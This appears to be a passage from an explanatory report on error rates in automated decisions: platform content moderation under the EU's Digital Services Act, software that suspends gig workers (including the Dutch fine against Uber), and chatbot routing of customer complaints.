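According to the platforms' own figures, about 2% of TikTok's automated removals in Europe and about 10% of all removals on Facebook and Instagram are mistakes. Independent reviewers of disputed decisions side with the user more than half the time, but the disputes that reach them are far from typical.

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules. Outsiders know more about it than about hiring because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), in full force since 2024, makes large platforms publish data on their decisions and lets users contest those decisions.

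### Matching, scoring and strikes

A platform catches copies of known material, such as a terrorist video, by storing a digital fingerprint of the original and comparing every upload with it. This works well if the list of fingerprints is right, but if someone adds an innocent video to the list, the software will remove every copy. The software also can't distinguish a terrorist's upload from a news report that uses the same clip.

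For new posts, platforms need prediction, which *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) distinguishes from matching. A model called a classifier scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. In an example from the curriculum of TSPA, a professional association for people who work in content moderation, the platform immediately removes posts that score above 0.99, sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up.

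As with the bank's underwriters, staffing limits how many cases people can review. If 60,000 posts a day fall between the two thresholds but reviewers can handle only 30,000, the platform can raise the lower threshold, which leaves more harmful posts up, or lower the upper one, which removes more innocent posts.

A newer method gives a language model the platform's written rule and the post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. If the rule changes, staff can edit its text, whereas a classifier may need thousands of newly labelled examples.

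Many platforms also record a strike against the author of each removed post and suspend accounts that collect too many. Suppose a platform suspends anyone with three strikes in 90 days, and two users who follow the rules each post 100 times in that period. Assume the software's errors are independent. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the first user's posts, her chance of suspension is about 0.015%. The second user researches hate speech and often quotes it, so the software wrongly flags 5% of his posts. His chance of suspension is about 88%. The strike system therefore protects most users from suspension over occasional errors, but not those whose ordinary posts are repeatedly flagged by mistake.

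### Suspended for tweeting "Memphis"

In March 2021, Twitter began suspending people for 12 hours if they posted the word "Memphis". Twitter told them they had broken its rule against posting personal information, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Users were soon tricking each other into typing the word, and the suspensions went on for several hours. Engadget reports that Twitter blamed a bug, apologised and restored the accounts. The exact cause is unknown, though TSPA suspects a person made a mistake that the automated system then magnified.

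The software applied the mistake to anyone who used the word, whatever they meant by it, while a human moderator who misunderstood the rule could have suspended only the people in her own queue.

Twitter found the mistake quickly because it was absurd, public and easy to reproduce. A similar fault involving a rare Slovak word might have lasted for months. In a study of 439 million decisions from late 2023 and early 2024, Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU and its close neighbours, so the fault could also have affected Slovak speakers in every EU country.

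### What does TikTok's 97.6% mean?

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, and 93.8% of its actions against violating content involved no human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok described 97.6% of its automated decisions as "confirmed as correct". If these percentages apply to all 112 million items, TikTok's software removed about 105 million of them, and about 2.5 million of those removals (2.4%) were mistakes, or nearly 14,000 a day.

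Whether 2.5 million is a good estimate depends on how TikTok confirmed its decisions, and the company has changed how it measures accuracy before. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report September 2023* defined accuracy as the share of appealed items that the company did not reinstate, about 94%. Its *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* used the share of all automated decisions that nobody overturned, 98.6%.

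The definition of accuracy can greatly change the reported figure even if the software stays the same. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 100,000 of the removals and the platform reinstates 6,000 posts, its accuracy is 94% by the older definition and 99.4% by the newer one, which counts every removal that nobody appealed as correct. The figure of 2.5 million mistakes could be about right if TikTok had people re-check a random sample, but it is probably well below the true number if the 97.6% rests on something like the newer definition.

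TikTok's worldwide figures look worse. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

The European total of 112 million includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. It is therefore not directly comparable with the roughly 27.8 million removals in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), which covers the first half of that year.

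### Meta's mistakes, as a percentage and as a count

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, from samples of the posts it has removed. These samples can include mistakes that nobody contested. But Meta judges the sampled posts itself, by its own rules, and outsiders can't check its decisions.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts moderation mistakes at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram. Social Media Today reports that Meta's precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to about one removal in ten on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram was wrong. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives the corresponding counts as more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2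 million on Instagram.

All of these figures describe the same three months. The 0.1% is small mainly because people post hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of them harmless. The precision figure is more relevant to someone whose post has just been removed. The two counts add up to more than 570,000 wrong removals a day.

### Do the platforms' reports match the EU database?

The DSA requires platforms to publish regular reports and to send the European Commission a record of each decision and the reason for it, which the Commission puts in a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports with the database for the second half of 2025, the first period in which every platform had to use the same reporting template.

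The table shows how many actions, including penalties short of removal, each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms and conditions. It also shows the precision and recall that platforms reported for their automated systems. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a system catches.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) | Reported precision | Reported recall |
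|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | None | 20.9 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 | 30.0 | 86% | 0.15% |

The two columns of actions should match. They are close for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, but TikTok reported about 90 million more actions than it filed in the database, and YouTube reported more than 170 times as many. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams or systems within a company may produce the two figures. X recorded almost all of its decisions in the database as made without automation, usually on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

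The quality measures are no more consistent. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software missed nearly every rule-breaking post, yet the company reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. The company was probably measuring something other than recall. TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the share of its actions that it took automatically. If TikTok used the same calculation for both, its recall leaves out the harmful posts that neither software nor staff found, which a recall figure should include.

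Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, alongside a recall of only 52%. Both can be true, because nearly all posts are harmless.

### Fifty million reversals

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

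Users never appeal most decisions, so the 30% is not an overall error rate. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied reported 630 million decisions in six months, while users of all platforms made an average of about 41 million appeals every six months. Still, the 50 million reversals show that platforms make many wrong decisions.

Appeals can also reveal a sudden problem, if the company tracks how many succeed and not only how many are filed. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled.

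Some Meta users may also have given up before appealing. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta did not give users a proper way to challenge its decisions.

### What Appeals Centre Europe found

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. One of these bodies received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms in a year, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. About 12,400 fell within its scope. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. They obtained and reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them:

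| What the user contested | Decisions after reviewing the content | Share overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

One successful complaint came from a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook had removed a picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored it about three months after the complaint.

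These percentages can't be applied to all decisions, because the cases are not a random sample. Individuals bring disputes they care about and expect to win. Campaign groups send cases in bulk, and three organisations that monitor hate speech supplied about half of the reviewed cases about posts left up. Another group sent hundreds of complaints about racist comments around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The centre also excludes some subjects, such as hacked accounts and copyright.

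Platforms also influence the sample, because they decide whether to send the centre the content. When they don't, the centre usually rules for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 cases. Including these cases would raise the share of decisions overturned from 59% to 88%, although nobody assessed whether the platform was right in them.

The same problem affects User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that when User Rights needed to see restricted content, two-thirds of its decisions were based on missing information. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, but they acknowledge this weakness in the figures.

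### Suspended accounts that nobody can review

People who are wrongly suspended can lose their contacts, their photographs and sometimes their income. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting complaints about suspensions in June 2025, and by the following March it had received more than 14,000. More than 5,000 fell within its scope, but it was able to decide fewer than 150 of them based on the content.

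To review a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine, a lower share than for posts. Suspensions may be more reliable than decisions about posts. But platforms may also find it easier to produce evidence when the case against the user is strong, and the 97% of eligible cases the centre could not examine could look quite different.

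A default ruling may not help the user much, because platforms don't have to follow the dispute bodies' decisions. Eder and colleagues report that at User Rights, TikTok's final handling of the content matched the recommendation in nearly 90% of its cases, but Meta's did in only about 13%.

When a platform complies, the user can have a penalty removed as well as a post restored. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike.

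### Harmful posts that stay up

Platforms also leave up a lot of material that breaks their rules. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,400 posts that people had reported as hate speech but platforms had left up, and decided that 70% should have been removed. For posts reported as misinformation, the share was 31%, so people who report posts are often wrong too.

Moderation software seems to miss more harmful posts in smaller languages. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. That share is high even for hate speech disputes, though digiQ presumably chose clear examples.

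When automated moderation misses a harmful post, the person who posted it has no reason to complain. The platform finds out only if somebody else reports the post or if it samples what people are viewing.

The platform may also profit from the mistake, because it gets paid for the fraudulent advertisements it misses, whereas a bank often loses money when it misses a fraud. Davy cites leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted picture.

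### Meta removes less, and TikTok employs fewer moderators

In January 2025, Meta decided to remove less content. It loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, required more confidence before its software removed a post, and stopped searching automatically for less serious violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), these changes halved enforcement mistakes in the United States within a quarter. By the second quarter the reduction was more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

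A platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts, so a fall in mistakes doesn't show that Meta had become better at telling good posts from bad. If a platform removes 100 million posts with 90% precision, it makes 10 million mistakes. If it then removes 50 million with the same precision, it makes 5 million, but it also leaves up 45 million posts that break its rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's quarterly spam removals fell by half at the time, from 730 million to 366 million.

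Violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% of what people viewed on Facebook. Meta said the prevalence of most types of violating content was largely unchanged. It reported further rises later in 2025 and attributed them largely to changes in how it labels posts, according to The Post Millennial.

Meta's error rates are hard to compare over time because the company changed its rules as well as its enforcement. A post that insults immigrants might have counted as a missed violation in 2024 and as permitted speech in 2025. Relaxing a rule can therefore reduce the recorded number of both missed violations and wrongful removals, even though users still see the same post.

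TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. Software made 94.1% of its removals. The Digital Services Act doesn't prevent such cuts. It sets no staffing level for moderation, although platforms need qualified staff to handle complaints, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*.

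TikTok's stated accuracy fell from 99.1% in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, to 97.6% a year later. The two figures are not directly comparable, because TikTok started counting comments in between and may have changed its definition again. The stated error rate more than doubled as the number of moderators fell, but the cuts may not have caused the increase.

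### Language models compared with human moderators

Replacing experienced moderators with language models may reduce accuracy. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, the model labelled posts about as well as lightly trained human moderators, but experienced moderators did better than both. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), researchers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, also found that professional reviewers were more accurate than the language models they tested, though the models were far cheaper.

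Both companies found that experienced people did better, and this is somewhat more credible because both have a commercial interest in automated moderation. But newer models are considerably more capable, so the gap may have closed. Many moderators also work under time pressure, so the careful reviewers in a test may be better than the people a model would replace.

A model could be as accurate overall as the moderators it replaced and still misclassify one kind of joke across the whole platform, much as Twitter's filter misclassified tweets containing the word "Memphis".

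Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it has begun to deploy more advanced AI after testing whether the AI made enforcement more accurate. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. Instagram's precision was just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so its share of wrong removals fell by more than a third. These figures, like the count of mistakes in Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), combine removals by software and by people, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new AI.

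## What happens when software rates and suspends workers?

Ride and delivery platforms suspend drivers much as social networks suspend users, except that a suspended driver stops earning immediately. Warehouses and call centres also use software to rate staff, though a manager there usually makes the final decision on dismissals.

### From tracked work to suspension

The software uses data on output, customer ratings and signs of fraud. In a warehouse, a handheld scanner records every item a worker picks, so the software can calculate how many items she picks per hour and the time between scans. A ride platform averages each driver's star ratings and compares each trip with the expected route to find drivers who take detours to raise the fare.

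The employer or platform then sets thresholds. For example, a warehouse worker below 90% of the target rate might get a warning, and a third warning in a month might lead to dismissal. A courier with a low score may keep his account but lose the ability to choose his shifts.

Deliveroo used a ranking of this kind in Italy, where couriers with the best records could book shifts first. In 2020 a court in Bologna found the ranking discriminatory because it penalised couriers for missing a booked shift without considering why, so illness or a strike lowered a courier's ranking just as oversleeping did. Such a ranking can also create a feedback loop. Part of Deliveroo's score depended on working the busiest evenings, and a courier whose score had fallen could find those shifts already taken. Deliveroo said it had stopped using the system.

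Other tracking data have the same gap. A picker's rate drops if a conveyor belt jams, and a driver who avoids a closed road appears to be taking a detour.

### Good drivers who fall below the cut-off by chance

Even when the data are accurate, a few ratings are weak evidence about a driver. Suppose a platform has 10,000 drivers, and passengers give either five stars or one. For 9,500 good drivers, each rating has a 5% chance of being one star, so their long-run average is 4.8. For the other 500, the chance is 15% and the long-run average is 4.4. The platform suspends anyone whose average is below 4.6.

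| Ratings per driver | Good drivers suspended | Poor drivers suspended | Good drivers as a share of all suspended |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 717 | 298 | 71% |
| 100 | 109 | 450 | 19% |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

When the platform judges a driver on 20 ratings, three one-star ratings are enough for a suspension. A good driver has a 7.5% chance of getting that many, but there are so many good drivers that they make up most of those suspended. Waiting for 100 ratings prevents most of these wrongful suspensions, but a dangerous driver then carries another 80 passengers before the platform acts.

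Frequent checks make the problem worse. If the platform checks each new batch of 20 ratings, a good driver has about a 54% chance of falling below the cut-off at least once in ten batches.

Chance can also make warnings look effective. Suppose the platform warns drivers instead of suspending them. The good drivers who receive a warning averaged 4.4 or less in the batch that triggered it, and they will average about 4.8 in the next batch even if none of them read the warning. To find out whether warnings work, the platform would have to withhold them from some drivers at random and compare the two groups.

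Collecting more ratings doesn't correct for customers' prejudice. If 7% of passengers give one star to any driver with a foreign accent, an otherwise good driver with an accent averages about 4.53, and more ratings only make her suspension more certain. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias on a home-repair platform. Customers gave minority workers slightly lower star ratings, which reduced their pay. The gap disappeared when the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down, perhaps because a mildly prejudiced customer will take off a star but won't call good work bad.

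### Uber's €825 million fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained about Uber to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 French drivers. The CNIL passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824.99 million, the second-largest so far under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

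The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) summarises the decision on events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits leaving decisions with such serious effects entirely to software.

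The signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips with no intention of completing them (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). Both patterns can have innocent explanations, such as roadworks or a passenger who never appeared, but the driver lost access before anyone checked. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*).

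The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Without that information, a driver may not realise that he needs to explain a closed road or a missing passenger.

None of this shows how often the software was wrong. The authority penalised Uber for leaving people out of the decision, which would be illegal even if every suspended driver had cheated. It has not published the number of drivers affected, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The size of the fine doesn't measure the harm either, because regulators calculate fines from a company's turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%.

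### Uber's reply and the appeal

Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review.

The accounts disagree most sharply about drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority says software sometimes deactivated them permanently, while Sterling reports for Reuters that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) instead reports that Uber "no longer" deactivates drivers permanently by software alone, which would imply that it once did. Reuters spoke to Uber directly, so its version of Uber's position is probably more reliable.

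Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, because it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At that rate, the total from 2018 to 2022 would be about 630, which is small for a company of Uber's size. But that figure excludes temporary suspensions, which may have been far more common, and even a brief one can cost a driver a weekend's income.

Earlier Dutch cases give some reason to be sceptical about Uber's human reviews. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had been involved in dismissing several drivers accused of fraud. Two years later the appeal court disagreed and found the reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold information drivers needed to understand the decisions.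 Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. These cases involved only a handful of drivers, so they don't show how Uber handled everyone else.

The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the violations. By 8 October 2026 Uber had appealed against the fine, and no court had given a final ruling. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million over other uses of drivers' data, and Uber is contesting those too.

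The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, who first complained six years ago. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data from Uber, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Lower pay without a suspension

Software can also reduce drivers' income without suspending them. In a separate case, the Dutch foundation WIE International is suing Uber over the software that sets drivers' pay and allocates trips. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337.

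These are a claimant's preliminary estimates, and the court has not tested them. The data came from requests for personal records, and drivers who lost money may have been more likely to make them. But a driver who is offered slightly worse trips has no single decision to appeal, so this harm is even harder to notice than a wrongful suspension.

### How often do platforms suspend the wrong people?

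In the OECD's survey of managers, 14% of firms had software to sanction poor performance. American firms were more likely than European ones to use software to monitor or evaluate workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). The OECD survey is the best evidence on how common such tools are in ordinary workplaces, but it doesn't show how often firms sanction workers by mistake.

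Most figures for platforms come from groups that campaign for drivers. *Fired by an App* (2023), by the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California, and about two-thirds said a platform had deactivated them at least temporarily. Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. In *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an account, and the platforms later cleared almost half of these workers, though that is only about 20 people. Reinstated workers have still lost income for the days or weeks they were locked out.

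Platforms have much better data and could use them to check their own decisions. They never see how a permanently deactivated driver would have performed, which is the selective labels problem again, but they can see how drivers behave after a temporary suspension. If those suspended for suspected fraud later behave like everyone else, many of the original flags were probably wrong, although some drivers may have become more careful.

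Companies have little incentive to check the software's decisions when workers are easy to replace. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Amazon executives expected automated management of its Flex delivery drivers to cause mistakes, but thought it cheaper to trust the software than to pay people to investigate. One driver, Stephen Normandin, said Amazon dismissed him by automated email over problems he could not control, such as locked apartment complexes. Amazon called such accounts anecdotal and said they did not represent most drivers' experience.

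### Warehouse targets

Documents published by The Verge in 2019 show that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. A lawyer for the company wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system and that it offered training to workers who fell behind. How much the override protected workers depends on how often supervisors used it.

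A target can do harm even when the software measures everyone correctly. In 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's internal studies had linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied partly on outdated documents. If the studies were right, a worker who meets her target and then hurts her back counts as a success in the productivity data, while her injury is recorded in someone else's figures.

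### What ratings and monitoring improve

Managers in the OECD survey often thought the software improved their decisions, but more than a quarter worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A similar share couldn't easily follow the software's logic. Managers' opinions are weak evidence of the quality of these decisions, since most managers don't find out which ones were wrong.

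The evidence about how people work is stronger. In *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar measured driving with phone sensors rather than relying on passengers' opinions. They found that UberX drivers, who are managed largely through ratings and incentives, drove better than taxi drivers working through the same app. Telling drivers how they had driven in the past also improved their driving, especially among the worst performers.

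Monitoring can also reduce dishonesty. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour, not because the restaurants replaced them.

A fixed rule also treats two workers with the same record alike, whereas a supervisor may overlook a friend's lateness and punish someone else's. This helps workers whom a supervisor dislikes, provided the record is right. But none of these gains requires software to suspend anyone. A platform can tell a driver that he brakes too hard and still have a person decide whether he should lose his account.

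### New rules in Europe and California

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires that a person make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account, and that the platform give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has done so.

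Under this requirement, if a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that her driver is drunk, the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend him at once. A suspected detour is much less urgent.

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying "solely" on software to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An employer that relies "primarily" on software must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the software, and describe the data about her if she asks.

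The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers may argue that their software only advised a manager. The required check could also be superficial, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. The reviewer could confirm that an employee's ratings average 4.4 without asking whether 20 ratings were enough or whether the customers were prejudiced.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That version also covered hiring and promotion and protected independent contractors, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. The 2026 bill still covered "deactivation" in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), but legislators removed the protections for gig workers before it passed. California generally treats Uber and Lyft drivers as independent contractors, so the new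 law will not help them when software suspends their accounts.

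## What happens to customers whom software sends to the wrong place?

A driver who writes to a platform about a suspension faces a second automated decision, because software usually chooses who, if anyone, will answer. Banks, airlines and energy suppliers use similar software. When it sends a customer to the wrong place, she may not realise that anything has gone wrong. She waits, repeats herself or gets a standard answer to a question she didn't ask.

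### From a message to a queue

Routing software first works out what the customer wants. A phone menu may ask her to press 2 for billing. In a chat, a model compares her message with a list of categories, such as a lost card or a change of address, and scores each one. The software then sets a priority, so a stolen card goes ahead of a request for a duplicate statement. Finally, it may send her to a chatbot, a general queue or a team of specialists.

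Companies can also rank customers by how much money they are likely to bring in. Public evidence about this practice is scarce, though *ShopEase* (2026), which describes a support system's design, lists a customer's tier among the details that can affect how a query should be handled. Ranking can create a feedback loop, because a low-ranked customer who waits too long may leave, which then seems to justify the low rank.

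### A stolen card filed as a billing question

*Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025) gives an example of how much a late fraud report can cost an American bank customer. The customer loses his debit card on 1 January and notices the same day. A thief spends $400 on 2 January and $600 on 6 January, and the bank sends a statement listing both payments on 5 February. The thief spends another $800 on 10 April, and the customer tells the bank on 30 April. Under federal rules he bears $500 of the January losses. He also bears the full $800 from April because it was spent more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement, which brings his share to $1,300 of the $1,800 total.

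Suppose he had contacted the bank on 5 February by typing "there are charges on my bill that I don't recognise" into its chat. The software picks up the words "charges" and "bill" and classifies his message as a billing question. Nobody blocks the card, because only a fraud report triggers a block. The chatbot sends him a page on how to read a statement. He writes again and joins the billing queue, where an employee eventually suggests that he ask the shops about the payments, then closes the case. The thief still has a working card in April. When the customer reaches the fraud team on 30 April, the team records that day as the date of his first report.

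Only the first step in this long chain failed. Everyone afterwards responded reasonably to a billing question.

The wrong label costs the customer the $800 that the thief spent in April. It may also delay the return of the rest of his money. A bank normally has ten business days to investigate a report, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025). But these deadlines don't apply to a report that arrives more than 60 days after the statement, and 30 April is 84 days after it. The customer could argue that his chat message was the report, and he might well win. He would first have to know the rule, and a copy of the chat would help.

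This example is invented, but regulators have described its parts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) reports that some chatbots recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. The consultancy RSM says investigations commonly stall while departments work out where to send a report. Even the right department may do little at first. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that in some scam cases, Irish banks and payment firms investigated fully only after the customer complained.

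One remedy is to ask the customer a question before choosing a queue. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this, built by researchers at the British bank NatWest and tested on about 3,000 cases. The agent sorts cases into fraud, scams and disputes. With the best model, it was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's phone menus. The paper doesn't give either system's actual accuracy, so this could mean a rise from 50% to 65% or from 70% to 91%. The customers in this test were language models imitating people from real call transcripts. When the bank's own specialists tried the agent, the gain was only 16.0%. The agent blocks messages that aren't in English, so a customer who reports a theft in Polish needs another way to reach the fraud team.

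### What a containment rate counts

Companies often judge a chatbot by its containment rate or deflection rate, the share of contacts that never reach an employee. These measures count a customer who gives up as a success.

The table compares two invented chatbots, each with 10,000 customers:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Got what they needed from the chatbot | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Gave up | 2,000 | 300 |
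| Left the chat and phoned another day | 1,000 | 200 |
| Went from the chatbot to an employee | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 65% |
| Share the chatbot helped | 50% | 60% |

A manager who compares containment rates will choose chatbot A, which helps fewer people. The rate can also improve when customers have to try repeatedly, because it counts contacts rather than people. Someone who tries the chatbot on three different days and then gives up is recorded as three successes.

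The company could check for repeat contacts about the same problem to find the 1,000 people who phoned later. It could find the 2,000 who gave up only by asking customers.

A survey by the payments firm Decta suggests that the gap between containment and resolution can be large. It covered 1,162 people whose payments a bank or payment app had blocked, and chatbots resolved 11.4% of cases, according to The Paypers' *Study*. Of those who dealt with a chatbot, 50.0% went on to an employee and 14.9% never got a resolution. If these figures describe the same group, the containment rate was 50%, more than four times the 11.4% resolution rate. Decta has a commercial interest in the subject, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

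### What customers complain about

By 2023 the ten largest American commercial banks all used chatbots. The CFPB received complaints about "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats the same unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One customer wanted to pay a credit card bill that was due the same day, but the chatbot kept returning him to the same answers and he expected a late fee. Another person disputed a debt with a company where he had no account, and its chatbot kept telling him to log in.

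British customers report similar problems. The charity Citizens Advice found that among people who struggled to reach a human adviser at an essential service, 44% had their problem resolved late and 14% gave up, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot*. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* gives a higher failure rate for adults under 35 (18%) than for those aged 65 and over (6%), probably because younger people use these tools more.

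None of this shows how often software sends people to the wrong place. The Better Business Bureau, an American non-profit that collects complaints about companies, received 33,809 complaints about AI and automation in 2025, up from 22,351 in 2023, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). But more companies were using AI by 2025, so the rate of failure may not have risen. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, by contrast, receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports. A customer whose stolen money is still missing will probably complain about the money rather than the software that misfiled her report.

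### Tests of language-model agents

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested language-model agents on business tasks. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange, but only about 35% of those that required a longer conversation. Newer models would very probably score higher, but the drop matters for routing because customers often leave out important details in their first message.

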